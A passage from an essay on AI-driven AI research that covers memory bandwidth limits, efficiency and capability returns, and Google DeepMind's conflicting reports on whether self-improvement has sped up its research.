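None of these models explicitly includes bandwidth, but it affects both inputs in the two-input formula. It partly determines how many AI researchers can run at once, how fast each one thinks, and how many experiments the chips complete.

The memory wall grows only when new generations of chips arrive. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has a fixed number of operations and bytes per second, so better software can only reduce how many operations and bytes each piece of work takes. When the chips are waiting for data, the work speeds up only if it needs fewer bytes.

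In the earlier example of Kimi K2.6, a GB200 rack needs about 3 milliseconds of arithmetic and 7 milliseconds of data movement to write a 1,000-token answer for an agent with 128,000 tokens of stored text. Data movement is the limit, so an algorithm that halves the attention memory makes the rack's chips almost twice as productive, while one that halves the arithmetic gains nothing. Once the attention memory has been cut by a little more than half, arithmetic becomes the limit, and researchers have to reduce both to gain more. At the efficiencies that Epoch AI measured on real systems, the two times are about 5 and 23 milliseconds, so moving less data could by itself bring a nearly fivefold gain.

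Tadepalli's efficiency return depends on this kind of improvement. His main estimate of efficiency growth comes from *The Price of Progress*, which is based on what open models cost to run, so it already includes compressed attention memory, larger batches and other methods of moving less data. A forecast based on how much arithmetic a model needs would miss these improvements. It is harder to say how long they can continue, because some, such as smaller number formats, have little room left to improve.

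SemiAnalysis found that making a model run ten times as fast cut each chip's output about thirtyfold. On those figures, an AI research team using the same chips would think ten times as fast but have about a three-hundredth as many researchers, so it would do about a thirtieth as much thinking per day. That could still be worthwhile for work that has to proceed one step at a time, but wasteful for work that many researchers can do side by side.

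Slow links and memory leave arithmetic units idle during experiments. Denain and Wu assumed that the Chinese companies' chips reached 15 to 35% of peak speed in ordinary training, a lower range than usual because the H800 has less bandwidth than the H100. Perfect software could therefore make such experiments three to seven times as fast, but only once. A program that already runs at half its maximum speed can at best double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to produce many temporary accelerations of this sort, which they call "growth spurts".

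AI researchers and experiments also use the same chips, so running more researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If researchers and experiments are complements, the company should eventually shift chips back to experiments as each AI researcher needs less computing. A laboratory that began by dividing its research chips equally between the two could at most double K, which would raise the ceiling from 32 to 64.

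### What the laboratories report

Google has given two different accounts of how far its loop has progressed. In October 2026 it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) alongside its new flagship model. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian article on the technology site iXBT, describes the report's findings. Based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up of AI research as a whole. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but a person still had to edit about 88% of code changes. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra investment and computing.

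At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that advances in self-improvement were behind the faster pace of the company's models (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). He also promised to keep people overseeing the process (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026).

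The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The index rose 30% faster after April, and a real change of that size can fail a statistical test on a few months of data. Google also released several more models between October and the interview. But neither article gives figures from Kavukcuoglu, who was promoting those models. The safety report is better evidence for the period it covers, because it gives measurements that did little to improve the company's image. METR's investigation of Anthropic, which attributed most of a twofold speed-up to AI, suggests that AI may speed up some laboratories more than others.

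Google's figures also suggest that Tadepalli is too optimistic about capability. Its engineers handed over 7.5% of code changes completely to AI agents in April and 11.9% in September, so the share that still involved people fell by about a twentieth. At the rate he uses, with time horizons doubling every 131 days, the work that still needs people should have shrunk by about two thirds in those five months. Code changes are not research tasks, and companies are slow to hand over work that AI could already do. But the gap is so wide that his capability return of 3.45 looks too high to describe what laboratories actually do, and it suggests that people, more than chips, were holding back Google's loop in 2026.

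Laboratories could test whether computing would limit progress once the supply of researchers no longer did. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. The answers would help us estimate ρ more precisely than another decade of factory data would.
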